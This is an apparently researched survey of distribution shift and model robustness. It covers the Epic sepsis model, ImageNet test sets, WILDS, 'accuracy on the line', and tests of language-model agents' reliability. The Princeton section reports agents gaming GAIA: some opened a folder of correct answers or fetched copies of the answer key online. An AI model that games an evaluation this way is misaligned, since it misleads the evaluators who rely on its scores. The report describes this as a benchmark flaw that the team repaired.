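In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that two models with the same design and training data often have different weaknesses. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data.

An epidemic forecast shows how this happens. In a standard model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal the growth rate, but not β and D separately. For example, infections grow by about 10% a day both when β is 0.2 and D is 10 and when β is 0.6 and D is 2. But the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case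 and about 1.5% in the second. Both pairs fit the early data, so choosing one on that basis is arbitrary, even though the choice changes the predicted peak tenfold.

Neural networks have millions of parameters. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, a number that sets arbitrary details such as the parameters' starting values. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

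Pre-training on a much larger set of images improved accuracy but did not remove the variation. Thirty copies of a larger, pre-trained model averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but still varied about nine times as much as they did on ordinary images. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

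A robustness result applies only to the trained model that was tested, so even a model retrained with the same data and code needs to be tested again.

### The Epic sepsis model and feedback loops

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

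Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and about 12% of its alerts were correct.

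Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined, rather than from different patients. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the intervention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The change in definition is a concept shift, which can occur even when the patients stay the same. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which may have acted as a shortcut, since a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

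In a later study at several hospitals, the Epic sepsis model also did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations.

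Those results are for the first version; Epic released a second in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems after each had adopted the new version. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the old version at every site. Because all four health systems had trained it locally, the study cannot show how well it would work without local training.

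The thresholds still differed greatly between sites. The score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or raise many more false alarms. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of alerts were right. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan.

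A deployed model can also create a feedback loop, in which its outputs affect its later inputs and the data that people use to judge or retrain it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of film recommendations, which change viewers' tastes and so change what the system recommends next. In the sepsis study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient could then count as a sepsis case that the model had predicted correctly.

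The 2026 study found little sign of a large effect of this kind. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, and all the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. The opposite error can also occur if a doctor responds to an alert and prevents sepsis. The alert then looks false, and a model retrained on that record would give similar patients lower scores.

### What remedies for shift assume

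No method protects against every shift. Suppose developers have X-rays from a new hospital but no diagnoses. The old link between image and diagnosis may hold there, but in principle every diagnosis could be reversed while the images stay exactly the same. For any model that answers "ill" or "healthy", the error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so a model that does well in one must do badly in the other. Nobody expects a complete reversal, but developers cannot rule out smaller changes in the link by looking at the images alone.

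*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that even someone who knows the whole training distribution and all the new inputs cannot estimate the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier unless some assumption determines P(y | x) in the new setting. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) concludes that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled data from the new setting. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) sets out to bound a model's error in use by its error on the training distribution plus a measure of the shift, but measuring concept shift still requires labels from the new setting or an assumption in their place.

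In importance weighting, developers multiply the loss on each training example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. This assumes that they know which part of the distribution has changed. Under covariate shift the ratio is Q(x)/P(x), because P(y | x) cancels, and under label shift it is Q(y)/P(y). If night scenes make up 1% of training images and 40% of use, each night image gets a weight of 40 and each day image a weight of about 0.6.

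The method fails if the training data contain no night images, because there is nothing to weight. It is also unreliable when there are few. In a set of 10,000 images, 100 night images would carry 40% of the total weight. The whole set would then be worth only about 610 images from the new conditions, by a standard formula that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. If the developers have assumed the wrong kind of shift, the weights can make the model worse.

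Invariance methods use data from several environments, such as different hospitals, to find relationships that hold in all of them. Developers then train the model to rely on those relationships and ignore the rest. This assumes that the misleading cues vary between the training environments and that the useful relationships will still hold where the model is used. A hospital's metal token is a good candidate for a cue to ignore, because its link with pneumonia differs between hospitals.

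Chest tubes are a harder cue to deal with because doctors insert them to treat collapsed lungs, so the two occur together in many hospitals. A model that relies on tubes may therefore pass a test of invariance. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model could miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who have not yet been treated. Removing a cue may also lower accuracy in familiar conditions if the cue would have remained useful.

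Developers who broaden the training data assume that new conditions will resemble something in the collection and that the added variety will weaken misleading cues. The X-ray study gives evidence both for and against this. The model trained on data from two hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, although the margins of error overlap. But when Zech and colleagues made the two hospitals' pneumonia rates very different, pooling the images gave the model a new shortcut. Balancing the rates removed that shortcut, but doing so required knowing which hospital each image came from.

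A dataset's size alone is a poor reason to expect it to cover a new setting. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue that neither size nor demographic balance can show that data are representative. For a medical system, they want developers to examine how the old and new settings differ in their patients, in how common the disease is, and in how hospitals select and measure cases.

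## Measuring performance under distribution shift

No remedy works for every shift, so developers need to measure how a trained model performs on data unlike its training data. This requires a second test set, which they can build by collecting new data, corrupting existing images, or using data from a different place, group of people or time period.

### Freshly collected test sets

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. For most of the 2010s, researchers commonly used its standard test images to score image classifiers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a second test set of 10,000 images built to check whether those scores held for new photographs.

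The researchers wanted the new test set to differ from the original only in its particular photographs, so they kept the categories, the source (the photo site Flickr), the upload period and the labelling instructions as close to the original as they could. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 candidate images and picked those that showed a given object. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency, and the researchers chose new images with frequencies similar to those of the original test images. The test result is the difference between a model's accuracy on the original images and its accuracy on the new ones.

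Most models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

Chance cannot explain losses of this size, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Another possible cause was that developers had spent years tuning their models on the same test images. In that case later models, with more tuning behind them, should have lost more. They lost slightly less, since each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were probably a little harder than the originals. They also built two other test sets from the same pool of candidates:

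| How the researchers chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked all three sets for wrong labels, so a detail of the selection procedure moved accuracy by about 14 points.

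*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced much of the main drop to the matching step. About ten workers judged each image, enough for only a rough estimate of its selection frequency. Some images got a high estimate by luck, and a second group of workers would select them less often. ImageNetV2 therefore contained harder images than its recorded frequencies suggested. After Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the frequencies and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

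Gaps of the original size still appear in recent results. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that one of the better versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, scores 82.9% on ImageNet and 73.5% on ImageNetV2. Given the correction, most of that gap probably reflects harder photographs in ImageNetV2. Anyone who publishes a new test set should say exactly how they chose its contents.

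### Artificial corruptions at graded severity

Damaging existing images avoids this problem, because the same photographs and labels appear in every condition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test images, each at five severities. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, snow, fog and heavy file compression. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate under corruption c at severity s, then its corruption error is:

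CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), summing over the five severities

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. Because some corruptions are harder than others, CE(c) divides a model's errors by AlexNet's to make the corruptions more comparable. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scored 76.7, with CE(c) ranging from 57 for brightness changes to 89 for a blur like frosted glass.

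A model can get a good mCE just by being more accurate in general. On undamaged images ResNet-50 makes 45% fewer errors than AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), but its mCE is only 23% lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculated how much each model deteriorates:

relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

By this measure the newer networks were no more robust than AlexNet.

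*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It applied 49 kinds of image change at up to three severities, for 133 settings in all. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, most mild changes lowered a model's score by a point or less, but the worst lowered it by up to 34 points. The largest losses came from resampling an image or warping its shape.

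How damaged an image looked was a poor predictor of how much the models' scores fell. Severe darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Turning the image upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest severity. Testers who try only the most damaged-looking images may therefore miss the changes that reduce performance most. The models were open-weight, and the largest had 30 billion parameters, so the losses may be smaller for the strongest commercial models.

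Testing on artificially corrupted images is a weak substitute for testing on natural variation. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. A model's robustness to artificial changes was at best weakly related to its robustness on unmodified photographs from new sources.

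Artificial corruptions can still help testers decide which images to use in expensive physical tests. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers on images rephotographed from a screen or a print. They ranked the original images by the probability a classifier gave the right answer after the image was corrupted, lowest first. Under mild conditions, the first 20% of images in this ranking contained 67% of the failures on screen pictures and 45% of those on prints. The same share chosen by the classifier's confidence on clean images contained 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would contain about 20%.

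### New places, groups and periods

The most direct test uses data from the kind of setting where the model will be used. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with natural differences between domains, such as hospitals, wildlife cameras, regions or groups of people. Each dataset fixes the task and the training data, and the domains vary in one or both of two ways.

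In domain generalisation, the test domains are absent from the training data. For instance, developers train a tumour detector on slides from some hospitals and test it on slides from another. The result is usually average accuracy on the new domains. In subpopulation shift, the model has seen every domain in training but the proportions change, and the usual result is the accuracy in the worst domain:

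worst-group accuracy = the lowest value of accuracy(g) over all groups g

One WILDS task is to identify land use from satellite images taken several years after the training images. Koh and colleagues give an example of a model that correctly classifies 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa. The task scores a model by its accuracy in the region where it does worst, so this model scores 32.8%, however few African images the test contains.

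Models trained with standard methods scored substantially lower under shift on all ten WILDS datasets, and existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap. However, Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which shift lowers performance and left out several on which it made no appreciable difference, including one on recognising objects in driving scenes from different locations. WILDS is therefore useful for comparing methods, but not for estimating how often shift lowers performance.

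Worst-group accuracy also exposes shortcuts. In Waterbirds, a dataset with artificial backgrounds, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. A classifier that relies on the background gets most pictures right but does badly on the few water birds over land. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% with standard training. Rebalancing the training data raises it to 85.8%, but this requires a group label for every image.

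Kumar reached 80.8% without group labels. A trained classifier applies one shared rule to typical images but fits the exceptions individually, so its predictions on the exceptions are fragile. Kumar applied a fixed perturbation to every training image and used the images whose predictions changed to rebalance the training data.

Small groups make these scores unreliable. One experiment in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) had only eight minority-group images for training and two for choosing between models. A model could classify those two correctly by luck, and the scores used to choose the models were much higher than their later test results.

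The lowest score among many groups tends to understate how well a system performs for its worst-served group. If a system is 90% accurate for each of ten groups and a tester tries 50 cases from each, the lowest of the ten scores will typically be about 83% by chance alone. A tester who finds a poor score for one group should test that group again on fresh cases before concluding that the system performs worse for it.

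Raising a model's accuracy on difficult groups can lower it elsewhere. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two vision-language models on increasing numbers of images with misleading cues. Both models improved on such images but got worse on ordinary ones. Developers should therefore report average accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy.

### Comparing drop, ratio and worst case

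Which system looks more robust can depend on the measure. Suppose two systems identify animals in wildlife camera pictures. Their developers test them in the parks where they collected the training data and in five new parks. The figures in this example are invented.

| | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original parks | 60% | 95% | B |
| Accuracy in the five new parks | 52%, 52%, 51%, 51%, 49% | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95%, 45% | |
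| Average in the new parks | 51% | 85% | B |
| Absolute drop | 9 points | 10 points | A |
| Share of accuracy kept | 85% | 89% | B |
| Growth in the error rate | 40% to 49% (1.2 times) | 5% to 15% (3 times) | A |
| Accuracy in the worst park | 49% | 45% | A |

System A's accuracy drops less mainly because it was lower to begin with. The ratio depends on whether one divides accuracies or error rates, so a report that gives a ratio should state which. An organisation that pools pictures from all five parks should choose B, while a ranger in the fifth park would do slightly better with A. Because B's failures are all in the fifth park, the buyer could also exclude that park from the intended domain and use B in the other four.

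Average and worst-case drops can also rank real models differently. On MMBench, figures from Saxena and colleagues imply an average drop of about 2.1 points for Molmo2-8B and 2.7 for InternVL3.5-14B, but Molmo2-8B had the larger worst drop, at 33.9 points against 29.4. The test had 869 questions, so differences of a few points are close to the margin of error.

As Wei and colleagues point out, a drop in accuracy equals the share of answers that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. If fog causes new errors on 100 of 1,000 images and corrects old ones on 60, accuracy falls by only four percentage points, even though the answers for 16% of the images have changed between right and wrong. Testers can see these changes only if they keep the results for each image.

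### Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

The steady ranking of models on ImageNetV2 is part of a wider pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models on familiar and shifted data and plotted one accuracy against the other. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years. For photos from new wildlife cameras, it was 0.88 among pre-trained models and 0.54 among models trained from scratch.

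Training a model on more data or for longer usually moved it along the line rather than off it. Even simple older methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training image, fell on the same line as neural networks.

The axes of these plots use a probit scale, which converts each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the probability of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty). If difficulty is normally distributed and the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier moves down by the same amount d:

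Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − d

With d = 0.4, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 81%, and one with 70% accuracy falls to 55%. The ranking stays the same, and the better classifier loses less. If the new images are more or less varied than the old ones, the result is still a line, but its slope is no longer 1.

Where the line holds, a technique may raise accuracy on new data simply because it raises accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as the gain above the line:

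effective robustness = accuracy on new data − β(accuracy on old data)

Here β is the accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model. They also defined relative robustness, the change in accuracy on new data when developers add a technique to a given model. A useful technique should improve both. For example, models trained to resist adversarial inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test with video frames. But among ResNet-50 models, this training lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

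Most techniques that Taori and colleagues tested gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which put some models one or two percentage points above the accuracy predicted from their results on the original test set. One model trained on 300 million images still fell slightly below its predicted accuracy.

Results for CLIP from *The Geometry of Robustness* show why one number is not enough. The table below adds a rough estimate of effective robustness, using the line that Recht and colleagues fitted in 2019 (new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2). ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier network misclassified.

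| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.4% | 61.9% | +6.2 points | 77.6% | 50.1% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet | 81.3% | 70.6% | +0.6 points | 65.6% | 36.6% |
| After fine-tuning with WiSE-FT | 82.5% | 73.1% | +1.7 points | 75.1% | 47.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by almost nine points but removed nearly all of the model's effective robustness. Accuracy fell by 12 points on ImageNet-R, which includes drawings, and by 13.5 on ImageNet-A. WiSE-FT, which averages the model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning, avoided most of those losses. A buyer with many drawings would still prefer the original model, though either fine-tuned model would be better for images like ImageNet's.

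### Evidence against relying on the line

Miller and colleagues found cases where the line could not replace testing in new conditions. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar tumour slides scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. One product could therefore work very well in a hospital where another with the same published accuracy is useless.

On several real datasets, models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. On such datasets, a team that picks its model by accuracy on familiar data, as is common, would reject the models that do best on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant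 to the task, can be enough to produce this inverse relation.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data can also be more accurate on shifted data overall, but less accurate on large subsets of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted test data for such subsets. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between familiar and new accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including some that affect the lining of the lungs.

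A model can do worse than another on three-quarters of the images and still have higher overall accuracy. Suppose model 1 is right on 70% of the images in this large subset and 60% of the rest, while model 2 is right on 68% and 90%. Model 2 has an overall accuracy of 73.5%, against 67.5% for model 1, because its 30-point gain on the remaining quarter outweighs its 2-point loss on the large subset.

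To reduce the risk of finding the pattern merely because they had searched tens of thousands of images for it, Salaudeen and colleagues used some models to select the subset and others to measure the correlation. The reversal persisted, though at a different strength, when the two groups of models had different designs. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal. The subsets varied widely in size, however. In PACS, a dataset that tests models on sketches, the researchers found a clear reversal in only about 6% of the images.

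In an earlier paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and other colleagues argued that many benchmarks are poor tests of whether models rely on shortcuts, because the misleading cues still work on the new data. In most leading benchmarks, models' accuracy on the new data still rises linearly with their accuracy on the original data, which the researchers take as a sign of this flaw.

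The line is a good description of the behavior of many past models under particular shifts, but it is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a new hospital or for a particular group of patients. A robustness requirement should therefore call for results from the setting where the model will be used.

### Language models and the unknown conditions of use

The tests described so far require a sample of the new data. A hospital can collect X-rays from its own scanners, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot cannot easily say what a representative sample of future conversations would be. Mukundan and colleagues argue that writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs does not solve this problem, because nothing shows that future use will follow it. What a user types next depends on the model's last answer, the interface and the user's own choices, so changing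 the model can change the inputs it receives. They conclude that a benchmark average cannot guarantee future performance without a justified link between the test questions and future use.

In a 2026 study by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual resources. Some users left out important information, and some did not follow good advice. Testing the models on complete, well-written case descriptions had measured their performance on inputs that real users did not supply.

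The problem is more manageable for a narrow task. If a hospital uses a model only to summarise its own discharge letters, testers can sample those letters. For broader uses, Mukundan and colleagues recommend testing a range of plausible scenarios and stating which tasks, users, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions the evidence covers.

Separate results for each scenario are informative because the loss in accuracy varies so much between them. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that longer inputs lowered accuracy on one task from 97% to 96%, an added distraction lowered it on another from 65% to 55%, and a change of language lowered it on a third from 98% to 83%.

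Choosing harder questions is a poor way to imitate distribution shift. *OODBench* (2026) compared how vision-language models lose accuracy on hard items and on out-of-distribution items. Losses on different samples of hard items had correlations above 0.9 with each other, but the correlation between losses on hard items and on out-of-distribution items was −0.65.

Leaked test items are a further difficulty, because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many tests and their answers are public. Suppose a model would get a share a of unseen questions right, a share c of the test has leaked, and the model answers every leaked question correctly. Then:

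measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a

If a model would get 70% of unseen questions right but has memorized the answers to 20% of a test, it scores 76% on that test. On a fresh test of equal difficulty it would score 70%, and a tester might blame distribution shift for the six-point drop. If both tests have leaked, a real loss of accuracy may not show in the scores. Salaudeen and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results. Vision-language models showed no reversal on the subsets they had found, but they warn against reading this as robustness because the models may have trained on the public test images.

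Writing new questions avoids leaks, but the new questions are written later than the originals. Over time, topics and vocabulary change, and correct answers go out of date. An answer key that names a prime minister who has since left office will penalise a model with current information.

Comparing models with different training cut-offs can help separate the effect of harder questions from that of exposure during training. Suppose testers give two models questions published in 2025 and 2026. The first model's training data end in 2024, and its accuracy falls from 72% on the 2025 questions to 70% on the 2026 ones. The second model's data end in December 2025, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 71%. The first model had seen neither set, so its two-point loss suggests that the newer questions are slightly harder. The second model lost seven points more, probably because it had trained on material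 from 2025. That material might include the test questions themselves or only useful background knowledge, and testers cannot tell which from the scores alone. They would have to search the training data for the questions, which usually requires the developer's cooperation.

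## Sensitivity of language models and agents to wording and tool faults

A language model can change its answer even when the task stays the same. Someone who asks a company's chatbot to "cancel my subscription" wants the same thing as someone who asks it to "end my plan". If the chatbot handles only the first request correctly, a test that uses only that wording will overstate its performance. Several kinds of change leave the task intact:

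| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Rewording | "Cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan" |
| Prompt format | The colon after "Question" becomes a dash |
| Order of options | The right answer moves from A to C |
| Renamed data fields | flight_number becomes flightNumber |
| Tool error | A web search returns an error message instead of results |
| Repeated run | Nothing changes, but the user asks again |

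A language model computes the probability of each possible next piece of text from the exact text before it, so any edit to the prompt shifts these probabilities at least slightly. The shift makes no visible difference when the model strongly favours one answer, but it can reverse the order of two answers that are nearly tied, say at 51% and 49%. An agent makes many such choices in a row, so a different search query at the first step can lead it to different web pages and a different result.

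Some of the variation between repeated runs is deliberate. Developers usually let a model choose at random among likely continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always chooses the most likely continuation, but runs can still differ because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The order of the additions inside a model can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

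### Prompt format, answer options and wording

An early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), compared prompts that differed only in formatting details such as spacing, separators and capital letters. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between formats.

The order of options can distort a score too. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and picks option A for the rest. It scores 70% if the right answers are spread evenly, but 60% if the right answer is never A. Testers can detect this by rotating the options and counting a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every order.

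Some multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each option, instead of asking it to name a letter. A right answer in unusual words can then score lower than a wrong answer in common words. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) paraphrased each option and scored it by its most probable version. This shrank the gaps between versions of the same test by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC, a set of science questions, and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a text. The method also narrowed the gap between English and Spanish for four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. Larger models are therefore still sensitive to wording, though these effects are far smaller than the extreme case from 2023.

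Rewording a prompt can raise a model's score as well as lower it. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), a thesis covering five models and 120 tasks, reports significant gains for many models from particular kinds of rewording, such as changes to the forms of words. A low score may therefore reflect a poorly worded prompt rather than a lack of ability.

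The same applies when an AI model is the grader. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sorts the differences between graders' instructions into six kinds. One is how the prompt describes the grader's role, for instance "You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge". Testers should keep the grader's prompt fixed when they compare systems.

Some tests find no effect from rewording prompts. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models which of two things to protect, such as a dog and a painting left out in the rain. It used an AI model to reword 285 prompts and kept the 262 versions that two judges both accepted. Across four models, it detected no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the dog or its equivalent first. However, choosing between two options is much simpler than completing a long task with tools, and an average can stay stable even when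 individual answers change in opposite directions.

### The Princeton tests of 15 agents

The fullest evidence on agents comes from a group at Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks:

- **GAIA** consists of questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code. The researchers used one part of it, a validation set of 165 questions. An answer counts only if it matches a short reference answer.
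- **τ-bench** simulates customer service at an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The researchers used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. For the test of wording, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For the test of the environment, the researchers changed the format of data and tools, so that flight_number became flightNumber and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. For the test of faults, they made each tool call fail with a probability of 0.2. Each robustness score is a ratio of accuracies:

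fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, 1)

environment robustness = min(accuracy with changed formats / normal accuracy, 1)

prompt robustness = min(accuracy with paraphrases / normal accuracy, 1)

The average of the three is the agent's robustness score. Overall reliability is the average of robustness, consistency between runs, and predictability, which measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

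After the first version of the paper, the team fixed several problems in its GAIA setup. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public site with the scores, agents could open a folder that held the correct answers. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases agents went directly to a website with a copy of the answers. Other problems lowered the agents' scores. For example, missing software made them fail every task with an Excel file. The team also blocked the common websites that host GAIA. The repairs matter for robustness as well as accuracy because an agent that looks up the stored answer will seem unaffected by almost any change in the task.

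### Results for faults, formats and paraphrases

Tool faults and format changes had little effect on most agents' accuracy. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, 14 of the 15 agents tested on GAIA kept at least 95% of their accuracy under tool faults, while the other, apparently GPT-5.2, kept only 62%. All 15 kept at least 91% when formats changed. Paraphrases separated the agents much more clearly, with scores from 0.66 to 1.00.

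The scores for Google's models, from Princeton's *Provider* page, show how these measures changed between generations:

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Fault | Environment | Prompt | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | GAIA | 79.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
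| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Newer models handled paraphrases better, but most still lost some accuracy. GPT-5.5 lost none on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The gap between its score of 1.00 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.84 is only three or four of the 26 tasks, so the ranking of individual models on τ-bench is uncertain.

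Rabanser and colleagues found that paraphrases did more damage on GAIA than on the airline tasks. They suggest this is because an airline agent has few valid actions, so it often makes the same booking change even when it slightly misreads the request. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and the error grows with each step.

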